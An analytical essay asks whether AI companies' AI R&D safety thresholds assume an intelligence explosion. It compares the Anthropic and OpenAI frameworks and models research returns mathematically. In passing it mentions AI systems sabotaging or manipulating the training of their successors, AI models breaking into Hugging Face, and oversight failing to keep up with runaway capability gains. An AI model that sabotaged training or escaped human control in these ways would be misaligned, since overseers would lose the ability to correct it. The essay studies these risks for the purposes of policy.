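# Do AI R&D Capability Thresholds Assume an Intelligence Explosion?

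## The thresholds, the explosion model and the objection

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company states which capabilities of its models call for which safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon have each published one. These frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are defined levels of AI ability or effect that trigger requirements when a model reaches them. The requirements can include stronger protection against theft of the model or limits on its use. Some thresholds concern obviously dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks.

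Other thresholds concern AI research and development (AI R&D) and apply when AI systems automate that research or greatly speed it up. Anthropic's threshold, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), refers to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Under its own threshold, Google DeepMind recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) lists automated AI R&D among Amazon's three critical thresholds. Automated research would take place through developers' internal use of their own models, and California law requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from that use.

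Here the danger does need explaining, because faster research harms nobody by itself. The best-known explanation is that AI systems that do AI research will improve themselves faster and faster until people can no longer keep up. Many researchers doubt this would happen, and the objection to the thresholds comes from that doubt.

### Automating AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides AI research into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research proper (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next). Automating AI research means handing these jobs to AI systems, which companies can do gradually. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities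 and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen of them described much the same path, in which tools first speed up human researchers, then AI systems take over whole sub-tasks while people still set the general direction, and finally AI systems run complete research cycles alone.

The industry is now somewhere along that path. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites Anthropic's own estimate that its Claude models led 26% of the company's R&D work in August 2026.

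### Four ideas that people run together

Recursive self-improvement is the loosest term in this debate, and whether it has begun depends on the definition. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that some definitions would cover almost any technology since the dawn of humanity, because people have always used tools to make better tools. Favaro and Clark reserve the phrase for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and write that AI has not reached this point. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applied it more broadly in the same year to AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, and wrote that it is "starting to happen across the industry" (quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*).

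*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group that met in October 2026 to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. The members soon found that they had to settle what the term meant, including whether it applies when people still carry out some of the steps. If it does, Conitzer remarks, recursive self-improvement already seems to exist. The term is safer to use in its weak sense, that AI systems contribute to making better AI systems, which leaves open whether progress accelerates.

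Full automation of AI research is a stronger and more definite idea. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the non-profit research group Forethought, describes systems that could substitute for any remote R&D worker at the leading AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues add that the AI must match human researchers' improvements at the same cost. They also distinguish the ability from its use, since a company might keep employing people because of regulation or slow adoption. Either way, full automation describes who does the work and doesn't specify how fast the work would be going a year later.

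Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. Suppose that human researchers double the efficiency of a company's AI software every twelve months, and that full automation cuts the time to four months. Three things could happen next, with AI doing all the research in each case. If every later doubling also takes four months, research stays three times as fast as it was before automation but doesn't accelerate further. If the next doublings take three months, then two, then one, the acceleration is self-sustaining. If they take five months, then seven, then ten, progress slows down again.

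A software intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI improving AI software, with hardware held fixed. Software includes the design of the models, the methods and data for training them, and the programs people build around a finished model. Self-sustaining acceleration is not enough for an explosion, because it could be slight or brief. Cunningham and colleagues think it likely that the links in the loop would change in strength as it ran. Forethought does not expect hardware to stand still, but holds it fixed to ask whether software could drive the process without waiting for new chips. That would let very dangerous capabilities arrive before anyone had prepared for them.

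Researchers define "intelligence explosion" differently even without the word "software". Cunningham and colleagues use it only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Field and colleagues gave their interviewees a milder definition, in which successive AI systems produce exponential growth and the process eventually needs no human intervention. A researcher could consistently expect one and rule out the other.

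### Good's argument and the step it skips

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he argued that a machine far better than every human at all intellectual activities could design even better machines, because designing machines is one of those activities. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

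Good's argument skips a step at the word "unquestionably". If a machine can design a better machine, then a better machine can exist, but the next improvement need not come sooner than the last. Each generation of AI is a more capable researcher, which speeds up progress, but it also faces harder problems because its predecessors have already found the easy improvements. Good's conclusion requires the first effect to outweigh the second, and he gave no argument that it would. Cunningham and colleagues identify this gap and add that a shortage of some other input could also stop the loop. Full automation therefore does not by itself imply acceleration. Even Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the phrase "recursive self-improvement", notes that many people have questioned Good's claim and treats the growth rate of such a process as an open problem.

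Good's argument also differs from the modern version in two ways that matter for the thresholds. First, it begins with a machine already far beyond human ability, whereas an AI R&D threshold can apply to systems that merely do researchers' present jobs well. Good thought this gap was small, judging it "fairly probable" that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. Second, he did not limit the process to software, and imagined a machine improving itself "by acquiring new equipment". The claim that software alone would be enough for an explosion came later and needs its own defence.

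### The objection

A critic can turn the missing step against the safety frameworks as follows:

1. A threshold for catastrophic risk needs a route from the capability to a catastrophe.
2. For automated AI research, the only such route is a software intelligence explosion.
3. The software intelligence explosion is a contested model, and nobody has established it as a finding.
4. So the threshold rests on a contested model.

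Nobody appears to have published the argument whole. Different people hold the different premises, and some of them would reject the rest.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute, because a safeguard makes sense only if something makes speed dangerous. A research scientist at a leading AI company, interviewed by Field and colleagues, doubted that a threshold fixed in advance would mark any such danger. The scientist thought the field might automate AI research and find it "not that big of a deal", in which case a ban would have held back useful progress. Of all the interviewees, this scientist came closest to raising the objection as a complaint about thresholds.

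The objection depends mostly on premise 2. The public figure who comes closest to asserting it is David Sacks, a technology investor who was then White House special adviser for AI and crypto, as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. In an August 2025 post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted with approval, Sacks wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He described them as "Predicated on a 'rapid take-off'" to artificial general intelligence, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals far behind. Sacks was attacking a set of warnings and did not mention safety frameworks. But if the warnings depend on a rapid takeoff, a threshold that depends on the warnings does too.

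People who take the explosion seriously sometimes talk as if premise 2 were true. A forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk". On that view, a good threshold is one that tracks the explosion. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, observes that almost all the discussions of AI safety he comes across centre on an intelligence explosion, and he doubts that they should.

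Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", are known as sceptics, but they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, roughly as electricity did. In a 2026 conference address, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan said that this picture holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He therefore partly agrees with premise 2, because he thinks a discontinuity would overturn ordinary expectations. However, he also sees dangers that need no discontinuity. He thinks a future in which AI systems own and run companies would be catastrophic for human dignity and democratic government, even if those systems behaved as their makers intended. He could not accept that an explosion is the only way for AI to do great harm, though he does not discuss whether automated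 research could do such harm without one.

Others do name such routes. Amazon ties its threshold to faster development of weapons and hacking methods. In 18 of their 25 interviews, Field and colleagues found the view that automated AI research would amplify the other risks of AI, and in six the fear that it would concentrate power in whichever company or country had it first. The early-warning defence of the thresholds builds on routes like these, so people who make that defence have most reason to attack premise 2.

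Premise 3 is much easier to support, since the model's own proponents accept it. Forethought argues that a software intelligence explosion is plausible, but calls it a hypothesis and concedes that the analysis may turn out wrong even in broad strokes. The model has prominent supporters. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reported that a group of AI pioneers and executives warned in September 2026 that the world is not ready for a rapid explosion. The model also has informed opponents. Nathan Lambert, a language-model researcher, wrote in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that AI research will get easier and faster "but we aren't heading for a doom loop", because progress has followed increases in computing power too closely. Ege Erdil, co-founder of a company that builds training data for automating software engineering, said in Transformer's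 *When AI starts writing itself* that automating research effort would be useful but would not by itself drive enormous gains.

Only two of the 25 researchers interviewed clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, and 20 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, and academics were more sceptical than company staff. The sample was small and not random (the authors invited 182 people), and the interviews took place more than a year ago. They are good evidence that people who know the subject disagreed, but a poor guide to how many now hold each view.

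Sacks's evidence also bears on premise 3. In the summer of 2025 the leading models had similar benchmark scores, and companies kept overtaking one another, which Sacks thought impossible during a rapid takeoff. This is a fair reason to think that no company had pulled far ahead by then, but it is weak evidence about what would happen after full automation, which no company had achieved. Sacks acknowledged that the situation could change.

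Critics of the intelligence explosion also dispute different claims. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the claim that AI will soon automate and speed up AI research from the claims that this will produce systems far beyond human ability and that those systems will quickly transform the world. Lambert disputes the loop itself. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves but denies that automating R&D is enough for superintelligence. AI as Normal Technology takes a similar line. Narayanan thinks self-improvement could greatly raise speed and efficiency, which a computer can check, without matching human creativity, which nobody knows how to test. He adds that many of the remaining obstacles lie outside the laboratory, such as clinical trials that take ten to fifteen years. These differences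 matter for the objection because an explosion that produced only faster and cheaper models would satisfy the mathematics of the loop but might not lead to a catastrophe.

The conclusion, step 4, is also too weak to show that companies should drop the threshold. A contested claim may still be true, and people often take precautions against disputed dangers. To get from step 4 to that demand, a critic must also assume that nobody should attach safeguards to a danger whose mechanism is still in dispute. Neither Sacks nor Narayanan argues for that assumption.

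### Three senses of "presuppose"

A threshold can "rest on" or "presuppose" the explosion model in its wording, in its justification, or in the choice of its level and required response. It can depend on the model in one of these respects but not in another.

A threshold's wording presupposes the model if the threshold can apply only when the model is true. For example, a company might promise an outside audit once its AI progress "keeps speeding up with no growth in staff or computing power". If the loop dies out, the promise never takes effect. But the company's reason for the audit might be that outsiders cannot plan without knowing how fast its models are changing. That reason holds at any speed of progress, so the justification doesn't depend on the model even though the wording does.

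The opposite case is easy to construct from OpenAI's documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement, which describes a model that would have the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Evaluators could look for that effect whether or not an explosion is possible. But according to Transformer, the 2023 version of OpenAI's framework described the danger as a runaway loop in which a "concentrated burst of capability gains could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react". If that burst were the only reason for the High threshold, and the loop were proven to fizzle out, OpenAI could still run the test but would have no reason to act on the result.

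The explosion model may also influence where a company sets a threshold or how strict it decides to be. Amazon's threshold applies when AI can "replace human researchers and fully automate" the development of frontier models that will pose severe risk. Its stated example of the risk, faster development of weapons and hacking methods, does not require an intelligence explosion. But a company worried only about faster weapons research might well act earlier, since partial automation also speeds up research. Full automation removes people from the process, which matters for both human oversight and the feedback loop. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* describes cycles in which each new model boosts the next with minimal human oversight. The explosion model may therefore have influenced the threshold's level, even though the threshold can be justified without it. If so,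 refuting the explosion model would give Amazon reason to reconsider the level but not to remove the threshold.

The four-step argument is about whether the threshold is justified, because its premises concern routes to catastrophe, and such routes are reasons for a safeguard. To defeat it, a defender has to show how automated research could lead to catastrophe even without an intelligence explosion. Pointing out that the threshold's wording never mentions an explosion doesn't answer the argument, and evidence that the company had one in mind when it set the level would do little to strengthen it.

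## What the companies' thresholds say and what they assume

Anthropic and OpenAI both define their AI R&D thresholds in detail, and both have changed their definitions. Anthropic's definitions have moved closer to the explosion model, while OpenAI's have moved away from it.

### Anthropic's definition from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's first safety framework, in September 2023, had no threshold for AI research. The company added one in October 2024 for AI systems that can significantly advance AI development, and the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two reasons. Such systems could bring rapid, unpredictable advances that outpace the company's ability to evaluate and address new risks. They might also be an early warning that AI could automate research in other fields. The first reason depends on progress being fast, but not on it accelerating, because evaluators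 can also fall behind fast, steady progress. The second would hold even if AI progress didn't speed up.

Anthropic split the threshold into two levels in version 2.1, released in March 2025. The lower level was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. The upper level was the ability to dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency.

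Anthropic explained that the danger at the entry level was generally sabotage by AI systems working inside the company, and did not depend on anyone stealing the model. Once a model crossed that level, the company had to identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them (Anthropic, 2026). An AI system doing a junior researcher's work could plant a flaw in the next model whether or not research was speeding up. For eleven months, then, Anthropic had an AI R&D threshold whose wording and main justification did not depend on research speeding up.

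Anthropic rewrote the whole framework in February 2026 as version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) explained that preset capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected, and that a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. The current framework has no threshold for entry-level research. A separate threshold for sabotage now covers AI systems that a company relies on heavily and gives extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic's main example is systems used within AI companies that could manipulate the training of their successors. This division is sensible, but it leaves the AI R&D threshold with fewer justifications besides the speed of AI progress.

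Version 3.0 set that threshold at compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the overall pace of AI capability progress. In version 3.1, released in April, Anthropic specified that it meant the overall pace. That is harder to meet, because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the pace of progress.

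In Anthropic's example of a doubled pace, a company normally triples its computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient each year, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so doubling the pace means gaining 81-fold in one year. If computing power still only tripled that year, the algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years. The company would therefore have to triple its software progress to double its overall progress.

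The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, still treated it as current in November. It clarifies whether AI tools that only offset a slowdown would count as crossing the threshold, which the earlier wording left open. A company that is running out of easy ideas might, without AI tools, progress at only half its best historical pace. If AI tools restored that pace, they would double the rate of progress relative to what would have happened without them, but the company would be moving no faster than it used to. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the slowdown from other causes might continue to offset the help from AI.

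A company now has to satisfy three conditions to show what Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration":

- It observes or expects progress at twice the rate that it would expect without significant AI contributions, and also at twice the fastest rate that it has seen without them over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
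- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

The third condition introduces the explosion model, or something near it. In its change log, Anthropic describes the threshold's aim as capturing "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and concedes that this has been difficult to define operationally. The word "dramatic" matters because AI systems that help build better AI systems would not meet the threshold unless their contribution was growing in a way that should speed progress up further.

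Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. This second criterion has no speed requirement.

Both routes address a concern broader than AI research. The threshold covers AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now it evaluates only AI research, because current systems are probably strongest there and the field is easier to assess. It adds that AI research alone could accelerate AI until all these threats "develop very quickly". This reasoning contains two arguments. The first is that AI able to replace a top research team might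 also design weapons faster, regardless of how quickly AI itself progresses. The second is that AI research matters because it speeds up everything else, an argument that becomes stronger the longer the acceleration lasts.

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop development. Its own plans include unconventional research projects on security, complete logs of critical AI development work, AI systems that search those logs for threats, and Risk Reports that an outside expert reviews. Its recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding. Anthropic says a developer should make a strong argument that state-backed attackers, the developer's own chief executive, and the AI systems themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe with its models. Anthropic says it cannot commit to those recommendations unilaterally. It promises to delay development only in some circumstances,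 such as when it clearly leads its competitors and cannot yet make that argument, but it remains free to pause at other times.

A company's models can also cross this threshold while the danger is still small. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, calls it an "early warning threshold". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already, but that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

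### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is more restrained than the 2023 version, which warned of a runaway loop. The 2025 version made self-improvement a separate category because of the risk of a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities" with severe and unpredictable consequences. A runaway loop would produce such an acceleration, but so would a single large speed-up.

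OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise this version of the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the work as a rewrite already in progress. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

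OpenAI's framework has two levels of self-improvement, High and Critical. The High level is equivalent to giving every researcher a mid-career engineer, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. In OpenAI's other categories, the High level comes with a harm of its own, such as more frequent biological attacks, but High self-improvement does not. OpenAI describes it as a milestone which suggests that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate", and as a deadline for making real progress on the safety research and security that the Critical level will require. The only safeguard listed for it is tighter security. The case for the High level therefore depends almost entirely on the case for the Critical one.

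OpenAI defines the Critical level as a model "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)", and gives two ways to recognise it. The leading indicator, based on what a model can do before its effects appear, is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator, based on acceleration that has already happened, is a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is progress equivalent to the step from o1 to o3 in only four weeks. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that a fivefold speed-up comes too late to be a useful trigger. This objection is to where OpenAI sets the threshold, not to the assumptions about AI progress behind it.

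OpenAI warns that at this level, new capabilities and risks, including risks to human control of the AI system, could emerge faster than its oversight could identify and reduce them. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's handling of Astra gives some idea of what that clause means in practice, although the case concerned hacking ability, not self-improvement. After early evidence that Astra might reach Critical, and after OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run of that training on hold. Some Astra training and testing continued under stricter security, while many other Astra workloads stayed paused until they could meet the new rules. This kind of halt is partial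 and temporary, but it is a much heavier response than Anthropic plans at its AI R&D threshold.

### The thresholds compared

The table sets out the thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI now use, along with the entry-level threshold that Anthropic dropped.

| Threshold | Wording | Trigger | Harm named | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: entry-level automation (March 2025 to February 2026) | AI can fully automate entry-level AI research work | Ability | Sabotage by AI systems inside the company | A written case on how the company has reduced misalignment risks |
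| Anthropic: full substitution (current) | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | Ability | Threats to international security and to the balance of power, possibly developing very quickly | Security research, full logging, alignment tests and externally reviewed Risk Reports; stricter measures recommended for the whole industry |
| Anthropic: dramatic acceleration (current) | Twice the normal rate of progress, plausibly because of automation, with greater acceleration likely | Measured or expected acceleration | As for full substitution | As for full substitution |
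| OpenAI: High | Same effect as giving each researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Estimated effect of the model's ability | None of its own; a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate | Tighter security |
| OpenAI: Critical, leading indicator | A superhuman research-scientist agent | Ability | Oversight cannot keep up with new capabilities and risks, including risks to human control | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
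| OpenAI: Critical, lagging indicator | A generation of improvement in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | Measured acceleration | As for the leading indicator | As for the leading indicator |

Google DeepMind and Amazon also frame their thresholds around what a model can do.

Anthropic's dramatic-acceleration clause fits neither heading neatly, because the company may act on an acceleration that it only expects. This has already mattered in practice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a November securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

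### How much evidence the companies require

Critics who object that the explosion model is unproven are applying a stricter standard than the companies apply to themselves. OpenAI gives a capability its closest attention only if the risk meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, so someone must be able to identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm. It must be measurable, so OpenAI must be able to find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm. The harm must be severe, with thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and there must be a "plausible threat model", or account of how it would happen. It must also be new, so that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools available in 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or have no feasible remedy.

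Holden Karnofsky used the same phrase in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, in which he asks that such thresholds be connected to a plausible threat model.

OpenAI's first criterion is close to premise 1 of the objection, so OpenAI and its critics agree that a threshold needs a route to catastrophe, but they disagree about how well established the route has to be. Under that criterion, OpenAI only has to identify a route, not show that events would follow it.

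This standard is low, but it excludes some risks. In the same revision that gave self-improvement its own category, OpenAI decided that political persuasion did not fit the criteria. It also put autonomous replication, in which a model survives and copies itself without human help, on a list for further research because the threat models were not mature enough. OpenAI thus judged that the path to disaster from automated research was better understood than the path from self-copying models.

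It gave little reasoning for that judgement, and self-improvement fits two of the criteria awkwardly. One requires an identified causal path to the harm, but OpenAI describes the consequences of rapid acceleration as hard to predict. The other requires tests. A test of research ability can show how much a model might speed up research, but the harm depends on whether the company's human oversight keeps up, which a test of the model doesn't measure.

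Even so, demanding proof would be unreasonable. Nobody can prove in advance what fully automated AI research would do, and by the time anyone could observe it, it would be too late to prepare. Companies also lack proof for their less controversial thresholds. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests could not show that the risk was high, and an extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway. Few people object to that decision, though a critic who required proof would have to.

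Few people doubt that a pandemic pathogen can kill millions, but it is uncertain how much an AI model would help someone make one. With automated research, it is also uncertain whether the mechanism that is supposed to cause the harm would work. Calling the harm "plausible" therefore depends on more uncertain steps than in biology, and a long enough chain of plausible steps can be improbable overall.

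It seems more reasonable to require stronger evidence for more drastic responses. Anthropic comes close to this in its separate threshold for sabotage, where a developer's safety case can be fairly simple while the risk is "merely plausible" but must become more thorough as the risk becomes harder to rule out. OpenAI doesn't adjust the evidence it requires for the threat model behind self-improvement in this way. It relies on the same plausible account for tighter security at the High level and for a halt to development at the Critical level, although the halt is harder to justify.

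OpenAI's lagging indicator partly makes up for this. A company that has produced new model generations five times as fast for several months knows that AI research can speed up that much, though it still has to judge whether its oversight can cope. But under the leading indicator, a superhuman research agent might trigger a halt before anyone had seen progress accelerate, and the case for halting would then rest almost entirely on the threat model.

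### Could they apply if no explosion were possible?

We can test whether the wording of these thresholds assumes the explosion model by imagining a world in which software improvements become harder to find so quickly that a software intelligence explosion cannot happen. In that world, automating research gives progress one large boost, after which it continues at the faster pace or gradually slows down.

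In that world a model could easily reach OpenAI's High level, since it only has to help researchers as much as a good engineer would. A model could also satisfy Anthropic's full-substitution route without speeding up research at all. If AI systems did the work of Anthropic's present staff at the same pace for three times the money, the company would have crossed the threshold. Amazon's full-automation threshold is similar. Google DeepMind's requires a significant acceleration, but one lasting boost would be enough.

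OpenAI's Critical level passes the test even though it mentions recursive self-improvement, because OpenAI explains the phrase as fully automated AI research, which does not imply that progress keeps accelerating. Neither of the level's indicators implies this either. A superhuman research scientist could exist in a world without an intelligence explosion and spend much of its time waiting for experiments to finish. The lagging indicator requires a company to maintain a high speed, but not to keep getting faster. If a company's model generations took twenty weeks each in 2024 and its last three took four weeks each, it has reached the Critical level with no acceleration beyond the first jump. A company whose generations took four weeks, then seven, then twelve would probably not have reached it, because it would not have kept up the pace.

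A company could also meet OpenAI's lagging indicator without fitting OpenAI's label. It could become five times as fast while people still chose the research directions, so its research would not be fully automated.

Anthropic's dramatic-acceleration clause is the difficult case. Under versions 3.0 and 3.1, a doubled pace was sufficient, which a one-off boost could achieve. Under version 3.4, the boost has to look likely to grow. A company that had doubled its pace but had good reason to think AI could speed it up no further would not meet the clause. Critics are right that, in this respect, the wording now depends on a claim about future AI progress.

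The claim is weaker than the explosion model, however. Suppose that AI systems have automated half the tasks in AI research and doubled the rate of progress. Next year's models will automate more tasks and triple the rate, and those of the year after will automate the rest and quadruple it. The acceleration then ends because no tasks are left to automate. Anthropic would have crossed its threshold at the first stage, when it could rightly expect greater acceleration, even though no explosion followed. The clause doesn't require hardware to stay fixed either, so growth in computing power could supply part of the later acceleration. The clause also requires only that greater acceleration seem likely, so Anthropic could meet it with a reasonable forecast that turned out to be wrong.

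A clause like this should also trouble sceptics less than the others do. If AI progress never shows signs of accelerating itself, the clause won't restrict the company unless the company misjudges the trend. The thresholds that pass the test are the ones that would restrict a company even without an intelligence explosion. OpenAI's Critical level could then stop development because progress was fast, even if it was steady, so OpenAI needs a reason to think that fast, steady progress is dangerous.

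## When AI research by AI would keep accelerating

Full automation would probably give AI research a large boost. Good skipped the question of whether progress would then speed up further, hold steady or slow down. In the standard model of this, economists weigh the growing supply of research against the growing difficulty of finding anything new. Much of the recent argument is about which numbers to put into that model.

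### The research production function

A research production function describes how quickly a field progresses, given how much research it does and how much it has already discovered. For AI software, progress usually means greater efficiency. If this year's methods can train a model to last year's standard with a third of the computing power, efficiency has tripled.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a common form of the function. This is the paper in which a group of AI pioneers and executives issued their September warning. Their equation amounts to:

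growth rate of efficiency = c × E^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is current efficiency, E is current research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, progress is only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to do some tasks in sequence. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling efficiency halves the percentage rate at which the same team can improve it further.

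When people do the research, E depends on hiring. A field then has to keep adding researchers just to hold its growth rate steady, as economists have found in agriculture, drug development and computer hardware.

If AI does all the research and the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort (E) therefore grows in proportion to software efficiency (A), so A can replace E in the equation. The growth rate is then proportional to A^λ ÷ A^β, or A^(λ − β).

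If λ is larger than β, this growth rate rises as efficiency rises, so progress accelerates. Each efficiency gain speeds up research more than the loss of easy ideas slows it down. If β is larger, easy ideas run out faster than the AI workforce grows, and progress slows. If the two are equal, efficiency keeps growing at the same percentage rate.

Researchers usually express the comparison as a ratio, r = λ ÷ β, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes r more concretely as the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research effort so far. An r of exactly 1 would be a coincidence, but Eth and Davidson suggest people might hold progress near that point by restricting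 research when progress seemed too fast and relaxing the restrictions when it slowed.

### Two worked cases

Suppose that a company has just automated its research, that the first doubling of efficiency takes 30 days, and that λ is 1. Each later doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, which is about 2.7 times as much if r is 0.7 and about 1.6 times as much if r is 1.5. The number of AI researchers also doubles each time, so each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the one before if r is 0.7 (2.7 ÷ 2), and about 0.8 times as long if r is 1.5 (1.6 ÷ 2).

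The table follows both cases through five doublings. It counts researchers and effort relative to the first doubling.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Effort needed (r = 0.7) | Days (r = 0.7) | Effort needed (r = 1.5) | Days (r = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Second | 2 | 2.7 | 40 | 1.6 | 24 |
| Third | 4 | 7.2 | 54 | 2.5 | 19 |
| Fourth | 8 | 19.5 | 73 | 4.0 | 15 |
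| Fifth | 16 | 52.5 | 98 | 6.3 | 12 |

With r at 1.5, efficiency rises 32-fold in about 100 days, and the next doubling takes nine days. The doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 145 days, at which point the equation gives infinite efficiency. The people who use such models expect the software to reach some limit first, where r would be zero because no amount of research could improve it further.

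With r at 0.7, progress slows from the start, but the same 32-fold gain still arrives in just under 300 days. For almost the same case, Eth and Davidson estimate very roughly that a year of progress would match the recent yearly improvement in leading AI systems from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. That year would start from systems that could already do all of AI research. Showing that r is below 1 therefore rules out a software intelligence explosion, but not a year of very fast progress.

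The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and λ affects how sharply. If r is 1.5 but λ is only 0.6, the acceleration is much gentler, with each doubling taking 87% as long as the last instead of 79%.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before anyone automates AI research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. In Eth and Davidson's crudest estimate, the typical computer algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year over several decades, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4, which they advise readers not to take very seriously.

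They put more weight on work by the research group Epoch AI on image recognition, which measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Epoch's central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

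Eth and Davidson first raised their overall estimate to between 1 and 4, because these studies miss both new capabilities and the improvements that developers make after the main training run. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and researchers in a software intelligence explosion would not. The final range includes both worked cases above.

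Chan and colleagues rely on a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Averaging across the three fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start from a recent estimate that efficiency doubles every 4.5 months and calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as today after eight or nine doublings, or about 17 months. This result holds only if r stays at this level and nothing else slows progress.

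This calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and full automation would probably increase that pace immediately. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands.

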